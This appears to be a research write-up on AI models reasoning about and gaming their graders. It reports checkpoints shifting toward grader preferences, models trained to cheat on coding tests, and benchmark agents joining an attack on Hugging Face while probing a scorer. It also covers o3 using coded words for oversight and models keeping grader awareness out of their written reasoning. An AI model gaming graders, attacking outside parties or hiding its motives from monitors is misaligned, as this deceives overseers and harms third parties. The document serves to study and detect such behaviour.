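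Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When two of those other parties disagreed, the gap between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to every authority. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on short Python tasks and in the promise scenario, but results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

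Training that rewards cheating strengthens the effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat on the tests. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. None of the cheats these models had learned appeared in the invented documents, so the training seems to have taught them something broader than those particular cheats.

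A fixed habit of finishing the task or writing in a certain style can't explain these results, because the same checkpoint behaved differently after learning different facts about the grader. The results are also only a partial test of the third prediction, because the grader's supposed preferences were new to the models but the coding tasks were not.

The experiment changes the answer to the question "What does the grader want?" and measures whether the model acts on it. It doesn't show why the model raises the question. The model could have learned a general rule, "recall what the grader wants, then do it", and follow it without estimating whether thinking about the grader is worthwhile. It would then raise the question out of habit and use the answer through a more flexible process, as in Morris and colleagues' account of people. The evidence for growth over training comes from a single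 training run, and most of the tasks were short.

### The agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark with tens of thousands of AI agents. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

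Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way. When a task is hopeless, information about the scorer may seem like the only information worth having. From the benchmark's published paper, the agents concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI ran no such check, in which case much of the agents' inquiry into scoring could not have improved their scores. This error alone doesn't show that they were following a habit, because an ideal planner with the same false belief would also have wanted to know about the check.

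One agent explicitly weighed whether to learn more. It had prepared a risky test related to the scorer but cancelled it minutes before submitting. It wrote that its existing evidence was more than 90% reliable, and it estimated that the test would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% to its own task. If passing is worth 1, these figures give an expected gain of at most 0.05 and an expected loss of at least 0.20, so the test wasn't worth running.

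This reasoning comes closer than any described so far to a written estimate of the value of computation (VOC), although the agent was judging an external experiment rather than a thought. The figures are also rough. The agent had put the risk above 10% a few sentences earlier, so it may have been justifying a decision it had already made.

Another agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its own task. It seemed to lose interest after other agents found no connection, which matches the second prediction for an agent pursuing an answer. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of time.

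Other agents collected information about the scorer that they could never use, because it would arrive after their own runs had ended. One acknowledged this and carried on because the results would help other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would have stopped. These agents may have had an aim beyond their own scores, or they may have learned a habit of cooperating. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations. Almost any inquiry can look purposeful if an observer chooses the aim afterwards, so a fair test must specify the aim in advance.

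The agents worried about how the scorer would judge their recorded actions but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would see both. METR suggests that they may have learned this in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning traces, or picked it up from the benchmark's paper or from background knowledge. If they learned it in training, then training shaped which questions about the scorer occurred to them.

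METR didn't investigate how training produced the agents' behaviour. It also relied heavily on AI systems to search and summarise more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it warns that these systems made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. The examples show that agents sometimes wrote such reasoning, but not how often it determined what they did.

### Motives that the traces don't reveal

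A model's reasoning about graders can be hard to recognise. During o3's training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to oversight from outside the scenario, and OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice this. The model also used "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably. The post concludes that the reason for the model's misaligned actions was "not directly interpretable" from its reasoning.

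A model can also stop writing about oversight without any change in motive. In the scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the deployed version of o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing about oversight while still thinking about it. Models can be aware of grading without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that found signs of grader awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When a model does clearly write down a motive, that motive may still not be what caused the action.

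Researchers could avoid relying on traces by making the model choose what to find out. For each problem, the model could open one of two notes, a hint about the problem or a description of the grader. The prompt would say that there are two possible graders. In the first version of the test, both graders would accept the same answers, and the model would open the note before answering. In the second, the graders would accept different answers. The third would be the same as the second, except that the model would have to submit its answer before opening the note. A model that seeks information to improve its score should choose the note about the grader more often in the second version than in the other two, whereas a model with a fixed habit should choose it equally often in all three. The problems should be of an unfamiliar kind, in case training has already taught the model when such notes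 are useful.
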